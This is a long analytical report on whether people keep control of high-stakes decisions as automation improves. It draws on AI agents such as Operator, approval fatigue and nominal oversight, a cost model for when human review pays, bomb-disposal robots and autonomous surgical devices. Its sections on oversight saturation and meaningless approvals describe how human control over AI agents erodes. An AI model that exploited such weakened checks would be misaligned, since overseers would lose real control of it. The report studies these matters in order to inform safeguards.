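# Do high-stakes tasks stay under human control as automation improves?

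## The claim and how it can be tested

People who automate work usually expect to hand over minor tasks first and keep the decisions where a mistake could do serious damage. OpenAI built that expectation into Operator, an early AI agent released in January 2025. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and Operator used a web browser on its user's behalf. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* sets stricter rules for actions that could do more damage. Operator could browse ordinary pages alone, but it was supposed to ask before submitting an order or sending an email. The user had to watch it closely on email and financial sites, and it was supposed to decline banking transactions altogether.

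In November 2026, OpenAI gave its newer agents, called Dots, a way to pay for things. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reported that users still review the items, see the total and approve the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

This expectation contains two claims that people often conflate. The order claim is that machines take over low-stakes tasks before high-stakes ones. The persistence claim is that people keep high-stakes decisions even after machines become able to make them. The first can be true even if the second is false. For example, agents might take over small purchases, then large ones, then a family's savings, and continue to even higher-stakes decisions without limit. OpenAI's plans for Dots look more like this than like permanently reserving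 high-stakes decisions for people. The essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, defends a version of the persistence claim.

The order claim is doubtful if, in some fields, machines took over the high-stakes decisions while people went on making the low-stakes ones by hand. It is also doubtful if the expected order appears for some other reason, such as how easily the work can be checked. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first widely adopted AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can verify in seconds. Tasks that are easy to check are often low-stakes as well, so automation that appears to move from low stakes to high may really be moving from easy checking to hard checking. Only tasks that are high-stakes but easy to check, or low-stakes but hard to check, can separate the two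 explanations.

Evidence against the persistence claim would be a case in which a machine became good enough at a high-stakes decision and people then handed the decision over to it. Testing the claim requires knowing when the machine became good enough and what happened next, because the fact that a person is in control today settles very little.

### Stakes, autonomy and forms of control

The stakes of an action are the harm that follows if it is wrong, including how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. Deleting a file that has a backup is low-stakes, while deleting the only backup may be very high-stakes, even though the keystrokes are the same. The stakes don't include the chance of a mistake, which is covered separately later in this report.

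Autonomy is the degree to which a machine chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines it in nearly the same way and distinguishes it from the range of things an agent can do. A program that runs calculations unsupervised around the clock has high autonomy, though it can do very few things. An agent with dozens of tools can do many things but has low autonomy if it stops for feedback at every turn.

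Engineers have long graded autonomy on scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea machines remotely; carmakers and surgeons now have their own scales. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their advice matches the order claim, since they recommend the operator level for high-stakes expert work and the approver level for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions.

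A single scale of automation doesn't show which parts of a task a machine does. Gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out are different jobs, and a machine may do three while a person does the fourth. For high-stakes decisions, the choice of action matters most, and human control over that choice takes four main forms.

| Form of control | What the person does | How it becomes nominal |
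|---|---|---|
| Remote control, or teleoperation | Directs the machine's movements from a distance | The picture arrives late, or leaves out what matters |
| Approval before action, or "human in the loop" | Agrees or refuses before the machine acts | Requests come so often that the person agrees by habit |
| Supervision, or "human on the loop" | Watches the machine act and can stop it | The machine finishes before the person could react |
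| Limits set in advance | Fixes beforehand what the machine may do, and takes no part in single actions | Nobody foresaw the situation, so the limits do not bite |

The last column describes nominal control, in which a person formally decides but lacks the time, information or attention to change the outcome. Each form of control can deteriorate into nominal control.

Real systems combine these forms of control. At Feng and colleagues' approver level, an agent's user can list in advance the actions that need consent, which combines limits with approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Amazon's Bedrock Agents as offering a plain confirmation for simple cases and a second procedure in which the person takes back control and changes the details. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering the forms by stakes,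 with a person in the loop above a certain value. It also warns that keeping a person in the loop, the strongest and slowest form of control, degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume rises.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields, each of which gave the person a different job. In aviation, the person was there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the job was to authorise consequential acts, and in machine learning it was to supply feedback for training. The user of an AI agent inherits all three jobs while also trying to get work done. The paper also collects reports of "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. According to the Singapore Consensus, Perplexity and Anthropic have both named approval fatigue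 as a core vulnerability. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems of the approver role.

Nominal control is hard to detect from outside because it produces the same records as real control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents that act faster than people can review, and notes that this can exist long before any failure reveals it. A log full of approvals is therefore weak evidence of control. Better evidence is how often the person refuses, how long they take to decide, and whether a refusal ever changed anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two conditions for meaningful control that also serve as tests: the system's behaviour must respond to the person's reasons, and it must be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it.

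### Inability and choice

The main difficulty in testing the persistence claim is that a task can stay with people either because machines can't do it or because people refuse to hand it over. Only refusal supports the claim, because if machines can't do the task, human control lasts only until somebody builds one that can.

People may keep control of a task because the stakes are high or because the agent can't reliably do it alone, and the two cases look alike from outside. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried out nine agent systems and found that most ran a whole task without asking anybody. A few could pause and give the user control, but they did so because they were stuck, for instance when they needed a password or payment details. An observer counting pauses would have mistaken these blocked programs for human control. Agents of that generation also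 had success rates that were often between 30% and 60% on tests of long computer tasks. Someone who approved every order Operator placed in early 2025 may have done so only because the agent was unreliable.

Still, Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, since even a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action. OpenAI's Operator agent provides a little evidence for this. When the company moved Operator to a newer model, o3, it still aimed to have the agent ask for confirmation before making purchases or sending emails, and still trained it to refuse banking transactions. But this is one company over a few months, with a model that still made mistakes, so it shows little about whether developers will keep such limits once mistakes become rare.

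Feng and colleagues also propose a trial that would separate the two explanations. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help and checks whether it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. The level at which it passes is the least human involvement the agent needs. If the rules require more than that, the extra involvement is a choice.

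Nobody will run this trial on an air-defence battery in wartime, so the test has to rely on historical evidence: what people did after a machine matched their performance, whether the same machine operates with less human control in another country or operating mode, and what reasons the people in charge gave. Even then, some cases will stay ambiguous, because reasonable people will disagree about whether a machine is "able" to do a job if it beats people on average but fails on rare cases that no person would get wrong.

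The choice of cases can also bias the test. Asked for examples of machines in dangerous work, most people would think of a bomb-disposal robot, a surgeon at a console or a pilot flying a drone. These come to mind because a person is visibly at the controls. An airbag also takes an action on which a life depends, but hardly anyone thinks of it as a decision that people gave away. A list of cases in which people are visibly in charge will therefore favour the persistence claim. Adding fields such as stock trading and driverless taxis, where no person approves each action, reduces the bias without removing it. A handful of hand-picked cases can refute a general rule and show how control is lost or kept, but they can't show how common either outcome is.

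### When a check pays

Suppose someone must decide whether to pay a person to check an AI agent's action before the agent takes it. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong and L the loss if it is. Let s be the share of that loss the decider bears, since customers or strangers may bear some of it. Without a check, the decider expects to lose p × s × L.

A checker who catches a share r of the errors reduces that to p × (1 − r) × s × L. The check itself costs c, which covers the checker's time and any harm from the delay. It pays when the saving is larger than the cost:

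c < p × r × s × L

Dividing both sides by p × r × s gives the review threshold, the size of possible loss above which paying a person to check is worthwhile:

L* = c / (p × r × s)

The figures in this table are invented, and each row changes one number from the row before.

| Situation | c | p | r | s | L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 | 1% | 0.5 | 1 | $1,000 |
| The machine errs a hundred times less often | $5 | 0.01% | 0.5 | 1 | $100,000 |
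| The checker then catches one error in ten | $5 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 1 | $500,000 |
| The decider also bears only a tenth of the loss | $5 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.1 | $5 million |

In the first row, people check a $2,000 order, but by the last row they don't check even a $4 million transfer, although a wrong transfer would do as much damage as ever.

Factories have already been through the first step. In 1986 the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed inspecting every incoming part if the fraction of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. This is the review threshold with r and s both equal to 1. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) applies the rule to car-part suppliers with about three defects in a million and concludes that a buyer should accept their deliveries uninspected. In Baudin's example,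 testing a sample of 260 parts from a delivery of 1,000 raises the chance that the rest are free of defects only from 99.6% to 99.7%. Baudin also concedes that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to quantify, because most of it is damage to reputation. L is also hard to quantify when the loss is a life.

The table lets r fall after p to reflect what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. She argued that the more a system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness fade, so the operator is least prepared when needed. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents. A better machine therefore raises the threshold both by making fewer errors and by weakening its operator's ability to catch them.

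The starting value of r depends on the setting. In OpenAI's tests of the first Operator, confirmations reduced errors by about 90%. But in the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read through an agent's recorded steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate, so c fell but r stayed about the same. One remedy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This should raise r, but it also raises c because it takes longer.

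Better-timed checks can save time. Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, either with a check only at the end or with checks at intervals chosen by a model of the user's time. The intermediate checks shortened the tasks by 13.54%, because people caught errors before the agent had built on them, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. But when an earlier round required a check at every step, one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself." The model minimises time on the assumption that people can redo whatever went wrong, so it suits spreadsheet work better than actions that may be impossible to reverse, such as paying a stranger.

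Catalini and colleagues are more pessimistic about the cost of verification. In their model, the cost of verifying a task rises with the checker's wage and with the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, and falls with the checker's experience. Experienced people check faster but may charge so much more that the check costs more overall. Once verification costs more than a firm will pay, and s is small, so that somebody else carries much of the risk, it is rational for the firm to deploy the agent unchecked. Liability law counters this by in effect raising s towards 1. In a 1947 case about a barge that drifted loose, the American judge Learned Hand weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability of injury times its gravity, and an owner who fails that test has to pay for other people's losses.

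The formula leaves out a third option, which is to do nothing. Eric Horvitz had included it in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which describes a program with a much humbler task, reading a user's email and predicting whether to open the calendar. The program acts, asks or does nothing depending on how likely the user is to want help and how harmful a wrong guess would be. The worse an unwanted action is compared with the benefit of a wanted one, the higher the probability that the user wants help must be before the program acts.

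When the stakes are very high, abstaining can be better than checking first. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for an agent that can act on a doubtful premise, pay to verify it, or abstain. Verification is a waste if the report wouldn't change what the agent does. This happens when the possible loss is so small that the agent would act even after an unfavourable report, or so large that it would abstain even after a favourable one because the checker could be wrong. In an invented example, the premise has a 1% chance of being false, the checker is right 90% of the time whether the premise is true or false, and abstaining loses $100. Verification can then be worth buying only if the possible loss is between $1,200 and about $89,000. By this reasoning, it makes sense for Operator to refuse banking transactions. The result also means that when a machine doesn't perform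 a high-stakes action, a person is not necessarily reviewing that action carefully.

People may still keep a check that loses money because the law requires it or because they want somebody to answer for the result. Such checks are the best evidence for the persistence claim because, if the machine can do the job, keeping them looks much more like a choice than a way to save money. When an action's possible loss exceeds L*, people may be checking it only to save money, in which case they will stop once L* rises above that loss.

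### When delay is deadly

In the worked example, c was $5, the cost of a moment's attention. Waiting for approval can cost far more. An airbag has to open within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, before anyone could approve it, even though opening at the wrong moment can injure or kill. Suppose, again with invented figures, that pausing for approval carries a 20% chance of a death valued at $10 million. Then c is $2 million. With p at 1%, r at 0.5 and s at 1, the review threshold is $400 million, far above the $10 million at stake in an action that might wrongly kill one person.

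Raising the stakes need not bring the check back, because the cost of delay often rises with them. Let d be the chance that waiting causes a loss as large as L, let k be the cost of the checker's time, and suppose the decider bears every loss. The check now costs k + d × L, and it pays only when

k < (p × r − d) × L

If d is at least p × r, the right-hand side is zero or less, and no loss is large enough to justify the check. With the first row's figures, this happens when waiting has at least a 1 in 200 chance of causing the disaster. With the third row's machine and checker, a 1 in 100,000 chance is enough. Machines can then take over tasks in the reverse of the order claimed, starting with a lethal decision that must be made in two seconds while people still approve trivial ones that can wait until morning. People can still set limits on the lethal decision in advance, or decide not to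 switch the machine on.

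## Bomb-disposal robots

Bomb disposal is dangerous, but it usually leaves time for a person to decide on each action. The British Army has used robots for it since 1972, and its technicians still direct them by remote control.

### How the Wheelbarrow came about

Until 1972, British technicians in Northern Ireland made terrorist bombs safe by taking them apart by hand. Early that year the army introduced the Pigstick, a disruptor that fires a jet of water into a bomb. Barfoot (2018), in *The Evolution of Counter IED*, explains that the jet pulls the components apart, disconnecting the power source from the timer and the explosive. But the muzzle had to be within three inches of the bomb, so somebody still had to walk up to the bomb to place the Pigstick.

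A decorated former bomb-disposal officer described what happened next in a letter that an MP read to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1998). Bombers began setting their timers to run out at about the time the technician would arrive. They also planted more car bombs, against which the Pigstick was almost useless. The army made its technicians wait before approaching, which protected them but meant that nearly all the hand-delivered bombs went off.

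Eight bomb-disposal operators died between January 1971 and August 1972. Lieutenant-Colonel Peter Miller, who worked on weapon trials for the army, built a remote-controlled vehicle, the Wheelbarrow, from a powered garden wheelbarrow, and teams began using it in late August 1972. Standing Well Back, a former bomb-disposal operator's blog, traces remote-controlled tracked vehicles back to French machines that carried explosives in 1915. Teams first used the Wheelbarrow to attach tow ropes to suspect cars, which they then dragged away from buildings. Miller later designed fittings that let it carry disruptors, including the Pigstick, so teams could attack a hand-delivered bomb within minutes of arriving instead of waiting for it to explode.

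Three operators died in the next sixteen months, so deaths per month fell by about half. The numbers are too small to prove much. If the monthly risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about one time in five. The officer wouldn't credit the fall to the robot alone. *The development of the British approach to improvised explosive device disposal* (2015), a Cranfield University thesis, argues that the most important changes were in how teams thought, as the army turned the lessons of each death into rules. Still, bombs destroyed more than 400 Wheelbarrows between 1972 and 1978, including exported ones, and some of those explosions would otherwise have killed a person.

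Later machines were much better built. The Wheelbarrow got tracks in place of wheels, and the army added Dragon Runner, a robot small enough to carry in a backpack. Cutlass succeeded the Wheelbarrow in Britain, and Gizmodo reported that it could disable a bomb in a quarter of the time. The American company L3Harris then supplied the T7, and the army retired the Wheelbarrow in 2019. According to DE&S's *First batch of high-tech robots delivered to UK forces*, L3Harris is also supplying 50 smaller T4 robots for confined spaces, under a £32 million project. Haptic feedback in the T4's controls lets the operator feel resistance when the arm touches something.

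The operator's job changed far less. In Shephard Media's *UK still trusts aged systems for EOD missions* (2011), Lieutenant-Colonel Andy Stevens of the UK Defence Academy argued that these robots were used in basically the same way as in Northern Ireland. The same is true of the T4, whose operator still neutralises the bomb from a safe distance.

### One bomb, step by step

If someone leaves a pipe bomb in the footwell of a parked car, the team evacuates the street and sets up its controls at a distance. Colonel Bob Seddon, formerly the army's most senior bomb-disposal officer, told Compston (2016, *Removing Risk with Remote Disruption*) that the usual distance for small devices is 100 to 200 metres. If the team sets up much further away in a city, the whole area becomes hard to clear and guard.

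The operator drives the robot to the car, watching through its cameras. Engineers have automated this step more than any other. In February 2025 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency, announced the results of a four-day trial in which robots opened and closed doors by themselves. The robots also climbed stairs. Some were robot dogs, which must decide where to place their own feet because no operator could steer four legs joint by joint.

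Next the operator inspects the bomb. Some robots have eight or nine cameras, but a person usually interprets the pictures. Software has begun to help find suspicious objects. In an Irish demonstration described in The Irish Times' *Inside the bomb squad*, an AI program searched drone images of a mock chemical attack and picked out a suspect suitcase within seconds. Dstl's 2025 trial included drones that used AI to detect threats and watch for people inside the cordon.

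If the cameras don't show enough, the robot can carry an X-ray panel to the bomb. The image helps the operator work out how the device is wired and where to aim. Standing Well Back describes a case from Paris, reported in 1906, in which an X-ray showed that a bomb's clock had stopped, so the technicians could take the bomb apart by hand. Dstl's 2025 trial covered identifying threats remotely with sensors on robots, but Dstl did not claim that software could read an X-ray and choose where to shoot.

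Finally, the operator positions the disruptor and fires it. Early disruptors worked from about five centimetres away, though later projectiles for some threats work from 20 to 30 metres. *Dogs of war*, an article in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, reports that Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot put a disruptor in the ideal position quickly and accurately during the trial. The article doesn't specify how much of that positioning the operator did.

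A human operator almost certainly decided to fire the disruptors, although the ministry did not say who gave the order. Its announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation*, used the word "autonomous" for the doors and for the drones' detection of threats, but not for the disruptors. It also presented the trial as a way to increase the number of tasks robots can "perform remotely".

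A later trial used AI to find explosives but not to dispose of them. The UK Government's *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*, published in April 2026, describes several weeks of tests at an army base in Essex. Dstl's team scattered dozens of replica mines and munitions over varied ground. Small drones sent sensor data to army operators, who used AI tools to locate and identify the objects. The team also showed that it could quickly retrain the AI models to recognise new threats. The government did not report how many mines the tools missed.

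The steps mostly fit the order claim. Robots can open doors by themselves, while people still decide when to fire. But the steps also get harder to check, which could explain the order just as well. An operator watching a camera can tell immediately whether a robot has opened a door, and can usually let it try again if it fails. Checking an aiming point requires studying the X-ray and working out how the bomb is wired, which is most of the work of choosing one.

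Mine detection is a weaker fit for the claim that safer tasks are automated first. A false alarm wastes a little time, but a missed mine can kill the next person to walk over it. AI is therefore being used in a high-stakes part of the work before it has taken over some safer parts, though so far it only assists people who are also looking for mines.

### What happens when the robot suggests the next move

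Operators in the field generally steer a robot's arm one joint at a time, with switches and joysticks. That works for an arm with three or four joints but is impractical for more dexterous machines. Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020), in *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*, tested four other ways of controlling a two-armed robot with seven joints in each arm.

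Twelve experienced operators took part. Six had expertise in bomb disposal, three of them as professional technicians. The other six had operated robots for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in a US government contest for disaster-response machines. The three tasks were putting a cylinder in a container, pulling a cylinder out of a box while holding the box still, and opening a cabinet to press a button inside. Each operator completed every task twice with every method, for a total of 288 runs.

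| Method | What the operator did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replica arms with camera views | Moved a small copy of the robot's arms, which the robot imitated | Fast, but more collisions than with suggested movements |
| Replica arms with an added 3D view | Did the same, with a 3D picture as well | Slower than with cameras alone |
| Virtual hands | Dragged the robot's hands to a target on a screen, then approved the planned movement | Slowest |
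| Suggested movements | Approved or rejected each movement that the software proposed | About as fast as the replica arms, with the fewest collisions |

The suggestions also reduced the operators' reported workload. The bomb-disposal group took longer than the contest group with the virtual hands, but the groups' times did not differ significantly with suggested movements. Operators approved each plan before the robot acted, and could reject it and take over. This took no detectable extra time compared with moving the arms directly.

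The conditions favored the software, because it had already learned the tasks from human demonstrations and the objects were always in the same places. The difference in collisions between using suggested movements and using the replica arms with cameras alone was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The experiment also had no condition in which the robot acted without approval, so it can't show whether the approvals prevented mistakes. It tested decisions about how to move an arm, which are much easier than deciding whether to fire at a bomb.

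Studies of technicians' attitudes to robots give some idea of how they might receive more autonomous machines. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they used every day. They expected different things from robots than from human teammates, although some gave the robots human traits. The robots were remote-controlled, so the interviews provide little evidence of what the same people would let a robot decide.

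Anderson and Mun, in *Technology Trust*, asked more directly what makes US technicians trust new equipment. In their first interviews, hands-on experience with a device mattered a great deal, and its reputation within the team mattered just as much. Technicians preferred simple tools and rejected new technology in favour of older systems they trusted. Anderson and Mun planned experiments comparing cable-controlled, remote-controlled and autonomous vehicles, to see whether a trust score could partly substitute for experience. Their early findings suggest that technicians might take a long time to accept even a capable autonomous robot. But they may be rejecting new equipment because it is unfamiliar, in which case their resistance should fade as they use it.

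### Why remote control has lasted

Bombs vary, and their makers try to deceive the people who disarm them. Ray Lane, a retired Irish bomb-disposal officer interviewed by The Irish Times, used to study captured IRA devices and ask himself how their designer would improve the next one. He also showed his interviewer an insurgent device with a mechanism made entirely of wood, which a metal detector would miss. Bombers could design bombs to defeat a robot that followed a fixed procedure, just as they designed them around technicians' arrival times in 1972. Retraining an AI model on new threats helps, but only after someone has survived an encounter with the new device and recorded what it looked like.

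Real bombs are also fairly rare in peacetime. Irish teams attended 145 call-outs in 2015 and found 25 viable devices. Even in Northern Ireland, where the British Army had dealt with more than 56,000 incidents by 2007, it made safe about 6,300 improvised bombs, or roughly 165 a year. Those are very few examples for software to learn from. But this explanation does not fit Afghanistan well. Lane recalls 57,000 incidents there in one year, most of them involving crude, mass-produced bombs. Seddon told Compston that British teams in Afghanistan had been unable to use their robots and had suffered more casualties as a result. So although similar bombs were plentiful, robots were not necessarily there to gather data on them.

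Limited dexterity explains some of the human control. Padraig O'Connor, whose company Reamda makes robots for the Irish army, told Compston that automatic grasping is difficult because small errors in each joint add up. Reamda keeps the total error manageable by keeping the arm almost folded when it reaches into the robot's own storage bay. But limited dexterity can't explain why a person decides when to fire. Once the disruptor is in position, firing takes only a signal. A robot could have sent that signal in 1972, but knowing whether to send it is the hard part.

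Commercial pressure to automate bomb disposal has been weak. Standing Well Back guesses that manufacturers built only a couple of hundred of the Mk 8 Wheelbarrow in the 1980s and 1990s, which left few sales to cover the cost of developing autonomy. The American market was larger, since a single workshop in Baghdad repaired about 1,800 robots in the year to April 2010. An army that badly wanted autonomous bomb disposal could have paid for the research itself, so the small market doesn't explain why armies didn't want it more.

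Bomb-disposal robots probably remain under human control because remote control had already removed most of the danger to the operator. Suppose, with invented figures, that walking up to a bomb carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a death valued at $10 million. A robot that removes this risk is worth $10,000 per call-out. If remote control reduces the risk to 1 in 100,000, the remaining expected loss is only $100. A fully autonomous robot might save that $100 and some of the operator's time, but it would have to make no more mistakes than the operator does. Remote control protects the pilots of armed aircraft in the same way, but surgeons who operate through robots were in little danger to begin with.

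Remote control also lowers the stakes of a wrong decision. If the team has emptied the street, a badly aimed shot may destroy a robot and break some windows, or destroy a building, instead of killing a technician. This weakens one reason for keeping a person in charge, but there is also less reason to remove the operator, who is already at a safe distance. The stakes remain just as high when people are trapped or otherwise can't leave the area.

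There are still reasons to automate bomb disposal. Arkin and Sukhatme (2015) argue in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* that autonomy could greatly shorten the tasks and let one technician run several vehicles. A robot that could continue after losing contact with its operator would also be useful. Radio used to be unreliable inside buildings, so teams connected their robots by fibre-optic cable, which could break or catch in the tracks. Radios later became more reliable, but Stevens still wanted every robot to have the option of a cable. As connections improved, there was less need for a robot that could work without one.

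Autonomy wouldn't remove all the remaining danger either. Technicians still sometimes put on a protective suit and make what they call "the long walk" to a bomb. Lane expects this to continue because bombers will choose places that robots can't reach.

### Was working autonomy ever refused?

Nobody appears to have offered an army a robot that could assess and disarm bombs as well as a technician, so armies have probably never had to decide whether to keep people in charge of firing.

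The closest examples to a refusal of autonomy are refusals of complicated equipment. *Purchase of robots ‘insurance premium’*, a New Zealand newspaper report from 1978, describes an army choosing the Wheelbarrow over two British rivals with more modern circuitry. The officer quoted thought the Wheelbarrow ideal for the job and easy to operate. This was a preference for simple controls, and nothing suggests that the rival machines could have made decisions on their own. The technicians in Anderson and Mun's interviews had similar preferences. When Dstl showed operators some autonomy in 2025, the ministry, which had an obvious interest in saying so, reported that they praised the technology.

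Fifty years of human control over bomb-disposal robots is weak evidence that high-stakes tasks stay with people as automation improves. For most of that time, people kept the decision to fire because no machine could make it well, and they had little reason to pay for one that could. There is more support for the claim that high-stakes tasks are automated later than others, because engineers automated movement while leaving the firing decision to people.

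Mine detection may be a better test. Dstl planned further trials in 2026 to guide the purchase of a system that soldiers could use in the field. If its AI tools eventually miss fewer mines than trained people, the army will have to decide whether soldiers may cross ground that only the software has checked.

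## Surgical robots and implanted devices

In surgery the patient carries the risk, whether the surgeon stands at the operating table or sits at a console across the room. Remote control therefore can't lower the stakes as it does in bomb disposal, where the team can clear people from the street.

The best-known surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon looks at a magnified 3D picture and moves two hand controls, and instruments inside the patient copy the movements on a smaller scale. Surgeons carried out about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, according to Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. This wide use supports the persistence claim, but more automated devices are evidence against it. Since about 1990, other machines have cut bone and reshaped corneas by following a programme,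 and since 1980, implanted defibrillators have shocked patients' hearts without a person deciding when.

### The scale of surgical autonomy

Surgeons and engineers usually grade surgical robots from level 0, with no autonomy, to level 5, with no surgeon involved. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) graded robots cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Their version of the scale starts at level 1.

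| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | da Vinci |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | AquaBeam, a waterjet that removes prostate tissue |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out once the surgeon agrees | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
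| 4: high autonomy | Operates almost independently, with minimal supervision | None found |
| 5: full autonomy | Operates with no surgeon involved | None found |

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 database records and found 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared from 2015 to 2023, including older machines that gained new clearances in those years. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. One of the level 3 robots mills bone, another positions needles for prostate biopsies, and the third harvests hair follicles for transplants. These jobs differ widely in their stakes. Nobody seems to have published a later count. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still relies on these figures.

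The 86% is a share of the models on sale. The share of robotic operations that a surgeon steers throughout is probably higher, because the da Vinci is so widely used. But the count leaves out some of the most autonomous machines in medicine, such as implanted defibrillators and lasers that reshape the cornea. Lee and colleagues analysed robots in the FDA's moderate-risk class, while these devices are in the high-risk class. Hardly anyone calls them robots either, and people tend to leave out machines that act alone, such as the airbag, when they list examples of automation.

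Experts also rate the same machines differently. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put bone-milling robots at level 4, one level above Lee and colleagues' rating. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, use Lee's scale but put AquaBeam at level 3 instead of Lee's level 2. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* rates most commercial systems at level 0. The FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015, on the grounds that every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That description fits poorly with a robot that mills a thigh bone while the surgeon watches.

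Much of the disagreement arises because the scale doesn't separate who makes the plan from who carries it out. Gumbs and colleagues rate bone-milling robots highly because the machine does the cutting. Lee and colleagues give more weight to planning, and note that the surgeon still reviews what the robot proposes. The claim that human control persists is about decisions, so planning matters more here than cutting.

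### Machines that cut by programme

ROBODOC, the predecessor of TSolution One, first operated on a patient in California in 1992. The operation began with a CT scan of the patient's thigh bone. The surgeon chose a hip implant and its position on a computer, and software turned that choice into a cutting path. In the operating room, the team clamped the bone to the robot and located reference points on it so the robot could match the real bone to the scan. The cutter then milled a cavity for the implant while the surgeon watched and could stop it. The surgeon thus approved the whole plan once, before the robot acted, and then supervised the cutting.

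Laser eye surgery follows the same pattern. As Gumbs and colleagues describe it, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine. One laser cuts a flap in the cornea and another removes tissue underneath to correct the patient's sight. The second laser fires hundreds of pulses a second, each removing about a quarter of a micrometre of tissue, so no surgeon could approve them one at a time. In stereotactic radiosurgery, the machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while the clinician supervises.

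These machines don't fit well with the claim that safer tasks are automated first. No surgeon can put back milled bone or vaporised cornea, and a misdirected dose of radiation can destroy healthy brain tissue. Meanwhile, researchers are still working on automating a much safer job, pointing the camera during abdominal surgery. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) describes a test in Hefei, China, in which a robot tracked a surgeon's instruments by itself inside a live pig. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports that a team in Qingdao had a robot run the camera while surgeons removed pigs' kidneys. If the camera drifts, the surgeon loses the view for a moment and can correct it. Some automatic camera control is on the market, on the Senhance robot, but the FDA first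 cleared that robot in 2017, 25 years after ROBODOC's first patient.

Surgical automation came first to bone because bone keeps its shape. A surgeon can fix trackers to it, and a scan taken a week earlier still shows where everything is. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* explains that organs in the abdomen bend, slide and vary widely between patients, and that the robot relies mainly on endoscope video for information about them. Khanna and colleagues also observe that the jobs robots do alone require simpler manipulation than keyhole surgery on soft organs. The cornea is soft, but it is transparent, lies on the surface of the body and stays nearly still once the machine holds the eye. Surgeons can also measure it in advance to within micrometres.

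Two more recent machines, both of which cut bone, also fit this explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* mentions a human trial of a robot that opened a path to the inner ear for a hearing implant, and *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes one that drills the jaw and places dental implants by itself. The main exception is the prostate. According to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), autonomous surgery began in 1991 with PROBOT, which removed prostate tissue. Its modern counterpart, AquaBeam, works only inside contours that the surgeon drew beforehand.

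People's willingness to let machines do the cutting has depended largely on the results. Before lasers, surgeons corrected short sight by making radial cuts in the cornea with a diamond blade. In an American study of that operation, 43% of eyes became noticeably more far-sighted over ten years. Surgeons switched to lasers when they offered a better alternative, and no lasting movement formed to keep the cutting in human hands.

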